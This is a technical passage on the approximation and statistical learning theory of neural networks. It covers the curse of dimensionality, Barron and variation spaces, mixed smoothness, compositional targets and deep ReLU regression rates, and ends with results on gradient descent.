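The number of examples needed grows in the same way. Even without noise, an example reveals the sign of at most one tent. With fewer than 4^d examples, at least one cell contains no example, and any prediction at its centre is off by at least 0.125 for one of the two signs. The 60,000 training images of MNIST would be too few for a general Lipschitz function of eight inputs, because 4^8 is 65,536.

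This example concerns the error at the worst input. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional cell lies near its walls, so the average height of a tent is only 0.125/(d + 1), or 0.00016 for d = 784. The minimax rate is more informative about average error. For Lipschitz functions, the squared error falls like n^(−2/(2+d)), so with 784 inputs, halving it takes 2³⁹³ (about 10¹¹⁸) times as many examples.

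Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It implies that no method can learn every Lipschitz function of many inputs from a realistic number of examples, but not that any particular function is hard to learn. The function that assigns digits to images may belong to a far smaller class, such as the class of compositions of functions that each take only a few inputs.

### Barron's theorem

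Andrew Barron's class of 1993 limits how much a function oscillates. Write f as a combination of waves,

f(x) = ∫ e^(iξ·x) f̂(ξ) dξ, and let C = ∫ |ξ|·|f̂(ξ)| dξ.

The vector ξ gives the direction and frequency of a wave, and f̂(ξ) gives its weight. Barron proved that if C is finite, then for every n, some network with one hidden layer of n neurons approximates f with a root-mean-square error of at most 2C/√n. The bound holds for every d and every distribution of inputs on the unit ball. For C = 1, 400 neurons are enough for an error of at most 0.1, whether there are ten inputs or 784.

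The proof uses threshold neurons, which compute step functions.

1. The difference f(x) − f(0) is a combination of waves of the form cos(ξ·x + θ) − cos θ, with weights |f̂(ξ)|. Each of these waves depends on x only through its position t along the direction ξ, which lies between −1 and 1. The wave is zero at t = 0 and has slope at most |ξ|. We can therefore build it from infinitely many tiny steps, up or down, whose heights add up to at most 2|ξ|.
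2. Adding up over all waves gives steps with a total height of at most 2C. So f − f(0) is an average of steps of height 2C, each with a plus or minus sign, and possibly the zero function.
3. Maurey's sampling argument, which Bartlett later used to cover networks with small weights, now applies with a total weight of 2C. For at least one random draw of n steps, their mean is within 2C/√n of f − f(0). Adding the constant f(0) gives the network.

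A steep sigmoid can replace each threshold. *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2022) reports that Lee Jones had already obtained the same rate for neurons that compute cosines.

### The variation space

The sampling step works for any average of neurons, whether or not it comes from a Fourier transform. This suggests a larger class, the variation space, which contains every limit of weighted sums of neurons in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most some fixed number M. The smallest such M for a function is its variation norm. For ReLU neurons, the definition also fixes the length of each neuron's input weight vector at 1 and limits the bias, since otherwise a neuron's output could be arbitrarily large.

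Functions with a small variation norm are easy to learn because a weighted average of neurons cannot match random signs better than the best single neuron does. The Rademacher complexity of the functions with norm at most M is therefore M times that of the class of single neurons with either sign. For ReLU neurons on the unit ball and n samples, this is of order M/√n in any input dimension.

Siegel and Xu determined the entropy numbers of this class up to constants. For ReLU neurons and M = 1, the best accuracy that m bits allow in the mean-square gap is of order

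ε_m ≈ m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

The extra term 3/(2d) arises because neurons with similar weights compute similar functions. Yuly Makovoz had shown that drawing separately from groups of similar neurons reduces the variance in the sampling argument. Siegel and Xu go further by interpolating between neighbouring neurons with polynomials in the weights, as one would for a smooth function.

*Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) proves the lower bound with a short argument adapted from Makovoz. Suppose the class contains m orthogonal functions of mean-square size r. Then it also contains every combination of them whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. A volume comparison gives at least 2^m such lists of weights, with the absolute differences between any two lists adding up to at least 1/2. Any two lists are therefore at least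 1/(2√m) apart in Euclidean distance. The corresponding functions are at least r/(2√m) apart, so m bits cannot give an accuracy better than order r/√m.

The last step is to find many nearly orthogonal functions. Siegel and Xu use narrow waves of width δ, each varying in only one direction. There are about δ^(−(d−1)) distinguishable directions and 1/δ positions along each, so their number m is about δ^(−d). A bounded variation norm allows a wave of height about δ, and the wave occupies a fraction δ of the ball, so its root-mean-square size r is about δ^(3/2), or m^(−3/(2d)). Dividing r by √m gives the stated rate.

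In terms of accuracy, the metric entropy is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), with an exponent below 2 for every d. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023) combines this with Yang and Barron's theorem to obtain the minimax squared error

n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

which is always slightly better than n^(−1/2).

Linear methods cannot take advantage of the small entropy. No linear space of n dimensions approximates the whole class with an error below order n^(−3/(2d)). For ten inputs, halving the error then takes about 100 times as many terms, compared with 2.9 times as many neurons in a network. A network needs fewer because its neurons can be chosen to suit the target, while the terms of a linear method are fixed in advance. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves a corresponding gap for learning, where shallow ReLU networks attain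 the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors but linear methods, including kernel methods, do not.

### The Fourier-based class is different

The literature uses the name "Barron space" for both Barron's Fourier-based class and the variation space, but the two contain different functions. The Fourier-based class, also called the spectral Barron space, has a smoothness index s and requires ∫(1 + |ξ|)^s·|f̂(ξ)| dξ to be bounded. When s = 1, this space lies in the variation space of threshold neurons, as in the proof above. The corresponding result for ReLU neurons needs s = 2.

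The reverse inclusion fails because a finite integral with s = 2 implies that f has continuous second derivatives, while a single ReLU neuron has a kink. Siegel and Xu measured the difference between the classes by comparing their entropy numbers. Those of the spectral class are of order m^(−1/2 − s/d), up to logarithms, so for s = 2 they are smaller than those of the ReLU variation class by a factor of about m^(1/(2d)). With ten inputs and a million bits, this factor is about 2, ignoring constants.

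For s = 1, by contrast, the Fourier-based class is too large to be contained in the ReLU variation space, as Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021) point out in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*. They also bound the class's covering numbers, measuring distance by the largest gap between two functions. Their upper and lower bounds on the entropy numbers differ only by a logarithmic factor.

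*Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* shows that deep networks attain the minimax rate n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)) up to logarithmic factors. The construction approximates f to within about N^(−1/2 − s/d) by a sum of N sines and cosines, then replaces each wave with a narrow ReLU network whose depth grows like the square of log(1/ε). Repeated doubling across layers produces high frequencies with bounded weights, though they would normally need large ones.

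The following rates ignore constants and logarithms.

| Class | Metric entropy | Minimax squared error | Examples to halve the squared error, d = 10 | The same, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | ε^(−d) | n^(−2/(2+d)) | 64 times as many | 10¹¹⁸ times as many |
| Spectral Barron, s = 1 | ε^(−2d/(d+2)) | n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)) | 3.6 times as many | 4.0 times as many |
| ReLU variation | ε^(−2d/(d+3)) | n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) | 3.4 times as many | 4.0 times as many |
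| Spectral Barron, s = 2 | ε^(−2d/(d+4)) | n^(−(d+4)/(2d+4)) | 3.3 times as many | 4.0 times as many |

For classification, Petersen and Voigtlaender assume that the boundary between the two categories is, piece by piece, the graph of a Barron function. Classifying by the sign of a Barron function with bounded norm would not restrict the class, because multiplying the function by a small positive number makes its norm as small as we like without changing its sign. They note that the resulting class has infinite VC dimension. Under the boundary assumption, the best possible squared error from n examples without label noise is about n^(−1/3) for large d, up to logarithmic factors, and networks trained with a suitable loss come close to it.

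### Deep variation spaces

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, extend the definition to any number of layers. Level 1 consists of linear functions with bounded weights and biases. Each further level consists of all limits of weighted sums of functions obtained by applying the activation function to functions from the level below, where the absolute weights add up to at most 1. Level 2 is the ordinary variation class. The definition limits the total weight but not the width of the network.

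Nakhleh and Nowak show that in many cases the Rademacher complexity and metric entropy of these classes grow only mildly with depth. For ReLU networks, the lower bounds for the shallow class still apply, and the exponents in the upper and lower entropy bounds are close when d is large. For one-dimensional inputs, depth adds almost nothing, since a fixed multiple of the shallow class contains the ReLU classes of every depth.

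Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that deep ReLU functions with a bounded norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any direction, whatever the number of inputs. The well-known results in which depth produces high frequencies with few neurons therefore depend on letting the scale grow from layer to layer. For example, applying the tent function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) L times in succession produces 2^(L−1) teeth with only a few neurons per layer. But the absolute weights in each tent add up to 6, so each application multiplies the bound on the norm by about six. If the total weight is limited, the teeth must shrink as their number grows.

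### Mixed smoothness

An older way to reduce the exponential growth with the number of inputs is to require additional smoothness, called mixed smoothness. A function f of d inputs has mixed smoothness r if differentiating it r times in each input gives a function with a bounded mean square. For r = 1, this derivative is ∂₁∂₂…∂_d f.

Counting boxes shows how mixed smoothness affects the entropy. We can divide each axis into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, independently of the others, and describe f by about one coefficient per box. For an ordinary smooth function, the size of the coefficient depends on the box's longest side, because the function may vary freely in that direction. Reaching accuracy ε therefore requires ε^(−d/s) small cubes. With mixed smoothness, halving any side reduces the coefficient by the same factor, so its size depends only on the box's volume, and we can ignore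 boxes with a volume below about ε^(1/r).

There are 2^j boxes of volume 2^(−j) for each shape. The number of shapes is the number of ways to distribute j halvings over d axes, which grows only like j^(d−1). The total number of coefficients is therefore of order

ε^(−1/r)·(log(1/ε))^(d−1),

and d no longer appears in the power of 1/ε.

The logarithm still matters in high dimensions. For r = 1 and ten inputs, there are 1.9 million boxes of volume at least 1/128, compared with 10²¹ cubes of side 1/128. For 784 inputs, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ boxes, far fewer than the 10¹⁶⁵² cubes but still too many to learn from data.

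In the mean-square gap, the entropy numbers are of order m^(−r)·(ln m)^(r(d−1)), which agrees with this count. The largest gap was much harder. For three or more inputs the correct power of the logarithm remained unknown until November 2026, when Bilyk, Neumayer and Ullrich (2026), in *The small ball problem for the Brownian sheet*, proved that for every d ≥ 2 and r > 1/2

ε_m ≈ m^(−r)·(ln m)^(r(d−1) + 1/2).

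The result covers periodic functions whose mixed derivative has a bounded p-th power average, for any finite p ≥ 2. For r = 1, it also covers functions on the unit cube that are zero whenever any input is zero. In that case the metric entropy is of order ε^(−1)·(log(1/ε))^(d−1/2) bits.

The additional half power comes from peaks. We place a smooth bump on each box of volume 2^(−j) and give the bumps independent, normally distributed heights.

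1. At a typical point, about j^(d−1) bumps overlap, so their sum has a standard deviation of about j^((d−1)/2).
2. Somewhere in the cube, the sum almost certainly reaches a peak about √j times higher. Bilyk and colleagues prove that the probability of staying below a small multiple of this height is exponentially small in the number of boxes, 2^j·j^(d−1).
3. A ball in the largest gap with this small multiple as its radius therefore contains only a tiny fraction of the random functions. Covering most of them takes a number of balls that is exponential in the number of boxes, so the number of bits m is at least of order 2^j·j^(d−1).
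4. To bring the functions into the smoothness class, we must scale them down by a factor of about 2^(rj)·j^((d−1)/2). The radius then becomes 2^(−rj)·√j, which, expressed in m, is the stated rate.

The same entropy bound settles how unlikely it is that a Brownian sheet, a version of Brownian motion with d time parameters, stays within ε of zero everywhere. The negative logarithm of this probability is of order ε^(−2)·(log(1/ε))^(2d−1). Bilyk and colleagues obtained their results with the help of AI and published a certificate for the proof checker Lean.

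*A remark on the entropy numbers of mixed smoothness classes* (Malykhin and Temlyakov, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, extends the result to functions whose mixed derivative is bounded at every point, with the same half power. If only the average absolute value of the mixed derivative is bounded, and r is greater than 1, measuring distance by the largest gap adds a full power of ln m. With one input, all these distances give the same rate. For some classes with r at most 1/2, the exact order is still unknown.

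The drawback of mixed smoothness is that it depends on the choice of axes. A function such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a kink along a diagonal line, so its mixed derivative is infinite there and has no finite mean square. A single neuron can therefore fall outside the mixed class with r = 1, even though it has norm 1 in the variation space.

### Inputs on a low-dimensional set

Another approach restricts the inputs instead of the functions. Photographs, for example, fill only part of the cube of all possible pixel values. A learner needs to be accurate only on inputs that occur, so we can cover those inputs and ignore the rest of the cube.

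Suppose K·δ^(−p) balls of radius δ cover this set for every small δ, where p is smaller than d. Take a Lipschitz function with constant 1 and values between 0 and 1. Cover the inputs with balls of radius ε/2, and round the value of the function at the centre of each ball to the nearest multiple of ε. The rounding and the variation within the ball each contribute at most ε/2, so the metric entropy is at most

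K·(2/ε)^p·log₂(1/ε + 1) bits.

The exponent is now p, the dimension of the input set. For smoother functions, one records a Taylor polynomial in each ball. This takes more numbers when d is large (785 per ball for s = 2 and 784 pixels), but the growth rate becomes ε^(−p/s), apart from the logarithm. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* cites several works that study deep networks under an assumption of this kind, including one by Nakada and Imaizumi from 2020.

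For example, a 28 × 28 picture can show a vertical line, one pixel wide, at any horizontal position. Moving the line by one pixel changes 56 pixel values by 1, so the image moves a distance of √56 ≈ 7.5. If intermediate positions blend the two neighbouring images, all the images lie on a curve of length about 200. At ε = 0.1, about 2,000 balls cover the curve, and the entropy is at most about 7,000 bits, compared with at least 10^472 bits for the whole cube.

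However, the constant K can be large, because small changes in a scene may move an image far in pixel distance. Noise is also a problem, because an error of 0.01 in every pixel moves a 784-pixel image by 0.28, more than five times the radius of the balls in this example. Real inputs therefore lie at best near a low-dimensional set, and the full dimension d matters again at accuracies finer than the noise.

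### Do these classes defeat the curse?

Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, dispute some researchers' claim that Barron's rate is evidence that neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality. They argue that the comparison is misleading because it involves different classes of functions. They also object to counting parameters. The function θ₁·cos(θ₂·cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where the brackets mean rounding down, can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as we like with only three parameters. The digits of those parameters must then store all the information about the target. If we count bits instead, no method can do better than the entropy numbers of the class.

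The ReLU variation class has the same entropy exponent as a smoothness class with s = (d + 3)/2, or 393.5 derivatives for 784 inputs. The class is easy to describe because it is small, and methods other than networks can exploit this too. Petersen and Voigtlaender credit Emmanuel Candès with the observation that n suitably chosen waves from an ordinary Fourier basis also approximate Barron's original class at a rate of n^(−1/2 − 1/d).

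Classes with equal entropy can contain different functions. Barron functions can have far fewer than d/2 derivatives in the usual sense. Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, proves that they have another kind of smoothness, which separates a function's dependence on direction from its dependence on distance from the origin. They have about d/2 units of this smoothness, so the rate n^(−1/2) has the usual form n^(−smoothness/d). The classes therefore include functions that classical theory treats as hard, such as a single neuron with a kink, but they exclude most Lipschitz functions.

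The excluded functions reappear in the norm. A single smooth bump, exp(−|x|²/2), is cheap, because its constant C is at most √d, or 28 for 784 inputs. Many independent bumps are expensive, as the signed tents show. Suppose all 2^(4^d) of these functions had variation norm at most M for threshold neurons. At the 4^d cell centres, the tents can match any pattern of signs with height 0.125, so the Rademacher complexity of the variation class on these points would be at least 0.125. But it is at most M times the complexity of single threshold neurons, which is small because half-spaces have VC dimension d + 1. Combining the two bounds gives

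M ≥ 0.125·√( 4^d / (2·ln(2k)) ), with k = (e·4^d/(d+1))^(d+1).

At least one of the functions must therefore have a norm of 7.7 or more for ten inputs, 4,000 for twenty and 2.7 million for thirty. For such a function of twenty inputs, the sampling bound M/√n falls to 0.1 only with about 1.6 billion neurons. The exponential dependence on dimension is now in the constant M instead of the rate. For classification, *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* (2020) likewise states that the norm needed to separate two categories may be exponential in the dimension. It calls this a worst case that one would not expect if the problem has low-dimensional patterns.

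The constants in the sharper theorems also depend on d, and Siegel and Xu say that theirs "may be quite large". These theorems offer only a small improvement in high dimensions. For 784 inputs and a million neurons, the extra factor n^(−3/(2d)) reduces the error by less than 3 percent.

These results apply to a real task only if the target has a moderate norm, which the theorems assume. A finite data set cannot show whether it does, because functions with a finite norm can fit any finite data set with distinct inputs. Slow growth in a network's norm as it trains on more data, or for longer, is only weak evidence of a moderate target norm, as *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2020) shows. In its experiments, shallow networks trained on targets outside the Barron class learned noticeably more slowly in higher dimensions, and their norms also grew slowly. The norm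 can increase substantially only if the training error falls by a large amount, so a network that is failing to learn its target may have a small norm for a long time.

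## 2017 to 2026: deep networks and the best possible regression rates

In 1994, Barron analyzed networks with one hidden layer by adding the approximation error, which is the distance from the target function to the nearest network, and the estimation error, which comes from having to find that network from noisy data. Schmidt-Hieber's *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (2017) did the same for deep ReLU networks. Earlier theorems for networks with more than one hidden layer, several of them by Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak, required an activation function at least as smooth as the target, which excluded ReLU.

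The setting is again regression with normal noise of variance σ² around an unknown function f₀. The learner fits a network to n examples by least squares.

### One inequality for both errors

Ou and Bölcskei combine the two halves in a single inequality, with a proof that mostly follows Schmidt-Hieber's. Let f₀ and all networks in the class take values between −M and M. The inequality holds under two assumptions.

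- **Approximation.** Some network in the class is within ε of f₀ in the mean-square gap.
- **Optimisation.** The learner returns a network f̂ whose average squared error on the training data is within ε² of the smallest in the class.

The expected squared error of f̂ on new inputs is then at most

C·(1 + σ² + M²)·( ε² + (log₂ N(ε²) + 1)/n ),

where C is a constant and N(ε²) is the covering number of the network class in the largest gap, at accuracy ε². The proof has three steps.

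1. Let h be the network within ε of f₀, and let r be the gap between f̂ and f₀ on the training inputs. By the second assumption, f̂ fits the data almost as well as h. Writing out the squares and cancelling the common noise terms gives, on average, r² ≤ 2ε² + (2σ/n)·Σ ξᵢ·(f̂(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)), where the ξᵢ are independent standard normal variables.
2. The sum would average zero for a function fixed in advance, but f̂ depends on the noise. Replace it by its nearest neighbour in an ε²-cover, which costs at most 2σε². For each member of the cover, the noise term is a standard normal variable times 2σ/√n times that member's gap to f₀. The largest of N such variables is about √(2 ln N), so the noise term is at most about 2σr·√(2 ln N/n). This is at most r²/2 + 4σ²·ln N/n, and we can move the r²/2 to the left-hand side.
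3. It remains to pass from the training inputs to new ones. The squared difference between a cover member and f₀ lies between 0 and 4M², so its variance is at most 4M² times its mean. Functions close to f₀ therefore fluctuate little, and for all N members at once the error on new inputs is at most twice the error on the training inputs plus a multiple of M²·ln N/n.

The cover must have accuracy ε² instead of ε because the rounding remainder in step 2 could match the noise perfectly. For a full smoothness class, this would raise the metric entropy from ε^(−d/s) to ε^(−2d/s). But for a network class of fixed size, the entropy grows only like log(1/ε), so squaring ε at most doubles it. Least squares over a suitably sized network class thus avoids the difficulty that Birgé and Massart found for rich classes with d > 2s.

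The inequality is useful for rates, but its constants are far too large for numerical guarantees. Ou and Bölcskei's proof gives C = 1,200, so with σ = M = 1 the second term falls below 1 only when there are more than 3,600 examples per bit of metric entropy.

### Squaring and multiplying with ReLU

In 2017, Dmitry Yarotsky worked out how many weights a deep ReLU network needs to approximate a smooth function, by showing that such networks can multiply. Schmidt-Hieber adapted his construction so that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value.

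The construction starts with the parabola x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. The k-th wave is a zigzag with 2^(k−1) teeth of height 4^(−k). The first wave is a single tent of height 1/4, which agrees with the parabola at 0, 1/2 and 1. At the midpoint of any chord of horizontal length 2t, the parabola lies exactly t² above the chord. The first wave is therefore 1/16 too low at 1/4 and 3/4, and the second wave has teeth of that height there. Each later wave corrects the midpoints between neighboring points where the sum already agrees with the parabola. After m waves, the sum agrees with the parabola at every multiple of 2^(−m), and its error elsewhere is at most 4^(−m−1).

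Each additional layer uses a few neurons to compute the next wave from the previous one, which reduces the error by a factor of four. Nine waves give an accuracy of one in a million. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 350 neurons for the same accuracy, because each neuron adds only one kink to the function.

Products follow from squares, since x² = x − x(1 − x) and

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)².

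By multiplying repeatedly, a network can compute any monomial, and hence any Taylor polynomial, to high accuracy. To approximate a function with smoothness s, place a grid of spacing 1/m on the cube. Give each grid point a hat function that is 1 at the point and falls to 0 at its neighbours, so that the hats add up to 1 everywhere. The network multiplies each hat by the Taylor polynomial at its grid point and adds the results. At any input only the nearby polynomials count, and each is within a constant times m^(−s) of f₀. About ε^(−d/s) grid points are therefore enough, and each needs on the order of log(1/ε) weights, so the network has

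p ≈ ε^(−d/s)·log(1/ε)

nonzero weights and a depth of order log(1/ε).

Ordinary piecewise linear methods gain nothing from smoothness beyond s = 2. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so they benefit from smoothness of any order s. However, the hidden constant is large. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem allows 141·(d + s + 1)^(d+3) weights per grid point, not counting a logarithmic factor. For ten inputs and s = 2, this is about 4 × 10¹⁶.

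The cover is the familiar one that rounds weights, except that it must also record which weights are nonzero. This takes on the order of p·L·log W bits when the weights are at most 1. The width W enters only through its logarithm, so the full network may have far more weights than there are examples, as long as only p of them are nonzero. With L and log W both of order log n, the metric entropy is of order ε^(−d/s)·log³(n). Setting this equal to nε² gives a squared error of order

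n^(−2s/(2s+d))·log³(n),

which is the minimax rate of the smoothness class up to the logarithms.

### Compositions of functions with few inputs

So far, networks only match what older methods already achieved, and the rate is still hopeless for large d. Schmidt-Hieber's main theorem concerns targets with additional structure. It assumes that f₀ is a composition

f₀ = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀,

where each gᵢ may have many outputs, but each output depends on at most tᵢ variables and has Hölder smoothness βᵢ. The learner does not need to know which variables belong together.

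Errors in the early functions pass through all the later ones. If g is Lipschitz, it changes an error by at most a constant factor. If g has smoothness β below 1, it can turn an error η into one of order η^β, as the square root turns an error of 0.0001 near zero into 0.01. Smoothness above 1 does not shrink errors, so it cannot make up for this. The effective smoothness of the i-th function is therefore

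βᵢ* = βᵢ · min(β_{i+1}, 1) · … · min(β_q, 1),

and the slowest function determines the rate:

φₙ = max over i of n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ)).

The theorem applies to least squares over networks with weights of at most 1, a depth L of order log n, a width of at least order nφₙ, and about nφₙ·log n nonzero weights. The squared error is then at most a constant times φₙ·log³(n). The proof approximates each function by its own network, stacks these networks, and inserts the result into the error inequality.

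For example, suppose f₀ combines 1,024 inputs in pairs, then combines the 512 results in pairs, and so on. After ten levels, 1,023 functions of two variables have produced one output. The following rates ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption on f₀ | Squared error | Examples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, no further structure | n^(−1/513) | 10¹⁵⁴ times as many |
| Pairwise, each function with β = 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
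| Pairwise, each function with β = 2 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as many |
| Pairwise, each function with β = 1/2 | n^(−1/1025) | 10³⁰⁸ times as many |

In the last row, the functions on the first level have an effective smoothness of only (1/2)¹⁰, so the advantage of the structure disappears. The constants also matter, because if every function can double an error, an error on the first level can grow by a factor of 2⁹ = 512 before it reaches the output.

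The same theorem covers additive models, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), which reach the rate n^(−2β/(2β+1)) for every d because addition is infinitely smooth. Sums of a fixed number of products of one-variable functions also reach this rate.

No method can beat φₙ by more than a constant factor if no tᵢ exceeds the number of variables available at any earlier level. The proof puts bumps with random signs or heights in the function with the slowest rate, as in the proofs for ordinary smoothness classes. The functions before it pass their inputs on unchanged, and those after it are powers x^min(β,1), which reduce the smoothness as far as the definition allows.

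The theorem is also consistent with Kolmogorov and Arnold's formula. For the class of all Lipschitz functions of d inputs, the outer functions in their formula can have a common smoothness of at most 1/d. With t = 1 and β = 1/d, the formula for φₙ gives n^(−2/(2+d)), the same slow rate as for the Lipschitz class, so writing a function as a composition improves the rate only if the parts are smooth.

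### Why wavelet estimators do worse

Wavelets are short waves at different positions and scales, and products of them form an orthonormal basis for functions of d inputs. A wavelet estimator uses the data to estimate the coefficients of f₀ in this basis and keeps some of them. Schmidt-Hieber compared it with networks on functions of the form f₀(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α ≤ 1. Networks attain the rate n^(−2α/(2α+1)) up to logarithmic factors, while wavelet estimators cannot do better than order n^(−2α/(2α+d)), even if an oracle chooses which coefficients to keep.

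1. With noise of variance 1, an estimated coefficient has a variance of at least 1/n. Leaving it out instead costs its square. The total squared error is therefore at least the sum, over all coefficients, of the smaller of 1/n and the squared coefficient.
2. Let h be a zigzag with teeth of width about 2^(−j) and height about 2^(−jα). As a function of d inputs, it forms ridges that run diagonally across the whole cube. A fixed fraction of the 2^(jd) wavelets at scale 2^(−j) then have coefficients of order 2^(−j(2α+d)/2).
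3. Choose j so that the squares of these coefficients are about 1/n, which means 2^j ≈ n^(1/(2α+d)). Each of them costs about 1/n, and together they cost 2^(jd)/n = n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

The target varies in only one direction, but the wavelet basis represents it box by box. For ten inputs and α = 1 the exponents are −1/6 and −2/3, so a million examples give 0.1 for wavelets and 0.0001 for networks, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the factor log³(n) is about 2,600 at this sample size, which raises the guarantee for networks to 0.26. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithms are probably an artefact of the proof. The comparison also covers only wavelets, and a method designed for functions of x₁ + … + x_d would do well too.

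### Besov classes

Taiji Suzuki extended the theory in 2019 to Besov classes, whose functions may be smooth in most places and rough in a few. Deep ReLU networks again attain the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) up to logarithmic factors. The network approximates f₀ by a sum of splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, and can use more fine splines where f₀ is rough. Linear methods cannot adapt in this way, and they converge strictly more slowly when a Besov class bounds only a low-power average of the derivatives. For example, they reach only n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3) for functions on an interval whose total upward and downward movement is bounded.

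Suzuki also studied functions with mixed smoothness r. The rate is then n^(−2r/(2r+1)) times a power of log n, and d affects only that power. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* lists mixed smoothness, compositions and low-dimensional inputs among the structural assumptions that weaken the curse of dimensionality.

### Removing the logarithms

Schmidt-Hieber's networks are sparse, meaning that most of their weights are zero. In 2021 Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer proved similar rates for fully connected networks, but with a factor of log⁶(n), which is about 7 million when n is a million examples. For Lipschitz functions of one input, the error bound n^(−2/3)·log⁶(n) is then about 700, even though the functions only take values between −1 and 1.

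Ou and Bölcskei removed the factor for Lipschitz functions. They use fully connected networks of constant width, with weights of at most 1 and a depth L that grows like n^(1/6). The calculation for one input, ignoring constants, is as follows.

1. Networks of this kind approximate every Lipschitz function to within L^(−2), which is n^(−1/3). The squared approximation error is therefore n^(−2/3).
2. At constant width, the network has on the order of L weights, and each takes on the order of L + log n bits in the rounding cover. Since L = n^(1/6) outgrows log n, the metric entropy is of order L² = n^(1/3).
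3. Dividing the entropy by n gives n^(−2/3) again. The two terms match, and no logarithm remains.

Describing a Lipschitz function to accuracy L^(−2) takes about L² bits, the metric entropy of the class at that accuracy. A network can do this with L weights because each weight carries about L bits. In the earlier worked examples, the bits that each additional layer added to every weight seemed wasted, but here the network uses them to store the function.

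Kohler and Langer's approximating networks had arbitrarily large weights, for which no finite cover exists, so their proof had to use the VC dimension. Ou and Bölcskei could use a cover because they kept the weights below 1. They state, without giving details, that the improvement carries over to Lipschitz functions of any number of inputs. The networks are unlike those used in practice, since the constants in the theorem imply more than 1,200 layers for a million examples.

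Their argument also shows that least squares attains the minimax rate whenever the hypothesis class approximates the target class to the minimax accuracy and its metric entropy, at the square of that accuracy, is at most a constant times that of the target class. This condition is not specific to networks, and sums of a few terms from a fixed dictionary of functions can also satisfy it, at least up to logarithmic factors.

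### What gradient descent finds

All these theorems assume that the learner finds a network with nearly the smallest possible training error. The training error is not a convex function of the weights, and no known practical method is guaranteed to minimise it. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the sparse networks, the learner would also have to find which weights should be nonzero.

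Schmidt-Hieber's theorem accounts for this problem with a quantity Δ, the expected difference between the training error of the returned network and the smallest training error in the class. If Δ is larger than the order of φₙ·L·log²(n), the squared error on new data lies between two constant multiples of Δ. Imperfect optimisation therefore always does harm in these classes, because a network close to f₀ has a training error near σ², and no network in such a small class can have one far below σ².

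A network with more weights than examples may fit the noise, so a tiny training error does not imply a small error on new data. Kohler and Krzyżak proved in 2021 that such networks can come close to the smallest training error without attaining the optimal rate. A theory of gradient descent therefore has to explain both why it fits the data and why it does not overfit.

One approach is to study very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. The network then behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Atsushi Nitanda and Suzuki showed in 2021 that averaged stochastic gradient descent attains minimax rates in this regime. But kernel methods are linear, so this approach cannot explain the advantages over linear methods that Suzuki had proved for least squares. A second approach, mean-field theory, describes how the distribution of the weights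 changes during training, but its results are often restricted to shallow networks.

In *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) analyse an algorithm that can be run in practice. It uses the logistic activation 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and works as follows.

1. Draw the input weights uniformly between −A and A, where A is of order n^(1/(2s+d))·log n, and the inner weights uniformly between −B and B for a constant B. Set all output weights to zero.
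2. Before training, choose r incoming connections at random for each neuron after the first hidden layer, and permanently delete the others.
3. Run gradient descent on the remaining weights. At each step, begin with a step size of 1/n and halve it until the training error falls by at least half of what the gradient predicts, or until the step size reaches a small minimum. Stop when the step sizes add up to 1.

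The theorem assumes independent examples, bounded inputs, outputs whose extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, and a target with smoothness s. The depth L must be at least log₂(s + d), rounded up, and r at least 4(s + d)². Finally, the width must grow faster than n to the power 8L·r^(L−1)·(d + 1) + 10, though still polynomially. The expected squared error is then at most a constant times

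(log n)^(4dL+3)·n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The extreme width makes the optimisation tractable. With high probability, the random initial network already contains a close copy of every small network needed to approximate f₀. Small changes to the output weights are then enough for a good approximation, and gradient descent behaves almost as it would on a linear model.

The network's function can be covered the way Kolmogorov covered smooth functions. Rounding every weight instead would give a useless cover, because there are far more weights than examples. The input weights stay near their initial range, the activation is smooth, and pruning limits how much the later layers can amplify a change, whatever the width. The function therefore varies little over distances much shorter than 1/A, up to logarithms, and piecewise polynomials on about A^d cells can approximate it. Since A^d is n^(d/(2s+d)) up to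 logarithms, dividing by n gives the minimax rate.

This removes the assumption of a perfect optimiser but requires a very wide network. Even in the simplest case, with d = s = L = 1, the width must grow faster than n²⁶, which is 10⁵² neurons for 100 examples. With ten inputs and s = 1, the depth must be at least 4, and the power of the logarithm is at least 163.

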